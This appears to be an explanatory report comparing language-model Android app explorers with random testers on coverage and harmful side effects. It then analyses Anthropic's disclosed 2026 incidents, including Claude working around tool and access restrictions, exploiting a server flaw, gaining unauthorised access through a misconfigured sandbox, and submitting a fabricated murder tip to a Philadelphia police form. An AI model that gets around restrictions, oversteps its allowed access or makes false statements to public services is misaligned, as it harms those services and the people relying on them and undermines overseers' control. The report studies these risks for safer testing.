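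| Explorer | Gmail (64 activities) | Text messaging (16 activities) |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 2 | 4 |
| GPTDroid | 3 | 3 |
| DroidBot | 5 | 8 |
| Humanoid | 14 | 7 |
| DroidAgent | 14 | 14 |
| LLM-Explorer | 16 | 13 |
| People | 18 | 12 |

Monkey explored very little of Gmail, while LLM-Explorer reached almost as much of it as people did. But using a language model doesn't guarantee good results, and it isn't always necessary. GPTDroid uses a language model to choose its actions and did about as badly as Monkey. Humanoid, which uses a smaller neural network to imitate human behaviour, matched DroidAgent, which uses a language model, in Gmail.

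An explorer can also reach the screen for writing an email without sending one. Zhao and colleagues didn't count messages sent, and they don't say which accounts the apps used. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues measured side effects. None of the three studies shows an explorer logging in or buying something unprompted, so that part of the argument rests on what language models can do when given such a task.

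*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* provides a little evidence that guides based on exploration can make an agent less careful. The researchers ran agents three times on each of 50 high-risk tasks, such as ones involving private or threatening messages. Without the guides, the agents behaved safely in 68.7% of the 150 runs. With them, that figure fell to 64.0%, while the share of high-risk tasks the agents carried out rose from 20% to 22%.

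The difference is only seven safe runs and three completed tasks, which could easily be chance. DroidTool's agents, which had tools instead of guides, behaved safely in about 71% of runs. The tools let the agents read more of the background, such as earlier messages, before deciding. But the agents also had extra safety instructions, so the tools may not explain the result. All these agents were carrying out assigned tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do while exploring.

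### Harm in one press or in several steps

Each argument may be right about a different kind of harm. Some harm takes only one press, such as calling the person whose number is on the screen. Monkey is more dangerous in these cases because it presses so often and may call the same person several times. LLM-Explorer performs less than a sixth as many actions and tries to avoid repeating them.

Other harm requires several correct steps. To order a pair of shoes, an explorer may have to choose a size, enter a valid address and confirm the payment. Monkey could run all night without completing an order, while a language model might complete one on its first attempt. Taking fewer actions than Monkey doesn't make the language model safe here, because a single order is enough to do the harm.

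A language-model explorer probably needs no more safeguards than Monkey, and perhaps fewer, when it tests an offline calculator or drawing app. The case for more safeguards seems stronger when the app is signed in to an email account or has a saved payment card, and it grows as language models improve.

Researchers could compare Monkey, DroidBot and a language-model explorer directly by running them in the same simulated shop and messaging app, with invented contacts and money, and counting the orders, messages and deletions. They should report totals for equal running times and for equal numbers of actions, since the explorers' ranking could differ between the two. Simulated phones that record every change already exist. Until someone runs this comparison, the clearest evidence of language models causing side effects comes from recorded incidents, such as Claude's unintended actions on live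 websites in 2026, rather than from studies of app exploration.

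## Claude's unintended actions on live websites in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the main account of these actions, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. It covers what Claude did while Anthropic was evaluating it or using it for its own work. None of the cases involved app exploration, so they are only indirect evidence about exploration agents. But they did involve live websites, and in one case the model was making up its own tasks on randomly chosen pages.

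### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic sorts Claude's actions into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that should have required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

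Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the agents' job was to solve problems by searching online, and that Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July. The blogger Willison (2026) explains that Anthropic checked its records because an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face that month.

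Neither the four categories nor the news reports in Fortune and The Straits Times (*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026) give the total number of cases. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The Straits Times lists the White House among the affected organisations, which may be a misreading of that briefing.

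Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It considers them much less serious than four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic is assessing its own model here, and outsiders can't easily check its assessment. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

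In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying access will stay off until its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviours like these". Anthropic is also changing Claude's training, which Сизов reports the company does not yet consider sufficient for searching and using a computer. The reported suspension applies to evaluations, so Anthropic's staff can presumably still use Claude on the live internet for their own work.

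### The false tip in Philadelphia

More is known about the Philadelphia case because the police described it publicly. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was writing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can share information about unsolved killings.

Claude filled in the form for one of the murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports.

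The tip went into the website's records marked as spam. It never reached the police department's Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it. The police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems or data.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. It shut down the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after discovering it. Anthropic met with them the next day.

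The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, closer to three months. The police said their own safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was still serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. They added that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

"Minimal" seems a fair description of the tip's impact. No investigator acted on it, and the known consequences were a records search and a meeting. But nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the tip. If it had got past the spam filter, someone at the crime centre would have had to assess a made-up sighting with no name or phone number to check it against.

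The process was apparently still running when Anthropic found the tip, since Anthropic then shut it down. It therefore had ten weeks when it could have filled in forms on other sites. Fortune mentions a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand, but doesn't connect it to the same process.

### The tip and Monkey's emergency call

The closest precedent is the phone in Google's monkey lab that called 911. In both cases, a test reached a public service that has to take messages from strangers seriously, and resetting the tester's machine would not have retracted the message.

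Monkey made its call by accident, whereas Claude wrote a message to suit the form. Claude had apparently decided that submitting a tip was a suitable example task, and the task required a believable tip. Skill at filling in forms helps a language model explore, but in this case it led Claude to write a false witness statement.

Someone happened to hear the emergency operator's voice, but a call made at night in an empty lab might have gone unheard. A web form makes no sound and at most shows a thank-you page, which an automated process may record as a success. With a list of every form submitted in each run, Anthropic could have found the tip within a day, though only after Claude had sent it.

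The remedies also differed. Google added the isUserAMonkey flag and kept Monkey running, which it could do because it made both Monkey and Android. Anthropic did not control the randomly selected websites, so marking its requests as test traffic, as Facebook did with Sapienz, would not have worked. Cutting off internet access protects every website without help from its owner, but it also prevents Anthropic from evaluating Claude on the live web, where people will use it. That is a serious drawback, but the restriction is reasonable given that Anthropic took ten weeks to notice a false police tip.

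### Explorers that don't look for another route

Many testing safeguards, such as barred key combinations, Monkey's package restriction and lists of forbidden buttons, depend on the explorer not looking for another route when something blocks it. Monkey or DroidBot might later reach the same function through a route the tester forgot to block, but being blocked doesn't make either tool search for one.

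An incomplete block therefore still helps against a random explorer. Suppose an app has ten ways to send a message, all equally easy to hit, and the tester blocks nine of them. A random explorer will send about a tenth as many messages as before.

Suppose an agent must send the message to complete its task, and it tries the ten routes in random order until one works. It has a 30% chance of finding the open route within three attempts and will certainly find it within ten. Blocking 90% of the routes slows the agent down but doesn't prevent the message, so it achieves very little if one message is enough to cause harm.

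Anthropic's disclosure shows that operators can't take this assumption for granted, at least with Claude, since even a few clear examples are enough to establish that it can fail. In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it. But a block that the operating system enforces could still hold, however persistent the agent is, if there is no other route to the same place.

The Philadelphia tip isn't evidence of Claude getting around restrictions, since no published account mentions any. The form was open to anyone, and Claude used it as intended except that it submitted false information, so a safeguard against persistence would not have stopped the tip.

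The Philadelphia case is the one most like exploration, because Claude was choosing what to do on unfamiliar pages and no user had asked it to contact the police. The agents that worked around restrictions were mostly trying to complete assigned tasks. An agent that must find a particular fact has a strong reason to get past any obstacle, while an explorer can note that a page is locked and try the next button.

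But an explorer may also have a reason to persist. An explorer told to explore an app "exhaustively" can't finish the job if a page is locked. One rewarded in training for each checkpoint it finds, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, misses the reward for any checkpoint behind a block. The disclosed cases don't show whether such explorers look for ways around restrictions, but an operator would be unwise to assume they don't.

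A restriction can also fail because someone set it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four more serious incidents, all of which happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A random testing tool could also have reached real systems through that connection, though it would have been much less capable of breaking into them. Turning off internet access is therefore a good safeguard only if someone checks that it is off.

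### How often it happens

Willison quotes Anthropic's July report, which found three incidents involving six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one run in 23,500. Similar figures for the October cases would make them easier to interpret.

The July search missed some transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other cases of similar or greater severity. That is much better evidence that such incidents are rare than a short list of cases would be, but it depends on how reliably one Claude model recognises another's misconduct.

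But the behaviour was common in the situations that had produced the incidents. When Anthropic recreated those situations, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. The rate across all runs was low, possibly because most runs never gave Claude a similar opportunity.

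The rate in the risky situation is probably the more important figure for an explorer that tries everything in an app, because it is likely to meet that situation eventually.

The most useful figure for the October cases would be how often Claude worked around a restriction when it met one. A list of cases can't provide this because it leaves out the runs in which Claude stopped. The rate could be one in two runs or one in ten thousand. The cases also can't show that language models are more likely than random testers to disturb a public service, since nobody has published a rate for Monkey's emergency calls either.

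There is a rough figure for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. An unofficial summary of its model card by hugobowne, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long run can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and a run had 200 completions, the chance of at least one workaround would be

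1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 2%

In 1,000 such runs, an operator would expect about 20 to include a workaround. This estimate assumes that completions are independent. If workarounds cluster in a few runs, as they might when a particular restriction provokes them, fewer runs would be affected. The true rate could also be well below 0.01%, or above it if the monitoring missed some cases. Even so, a rate that seems negligible for one response can matter to an operator running many explorers.
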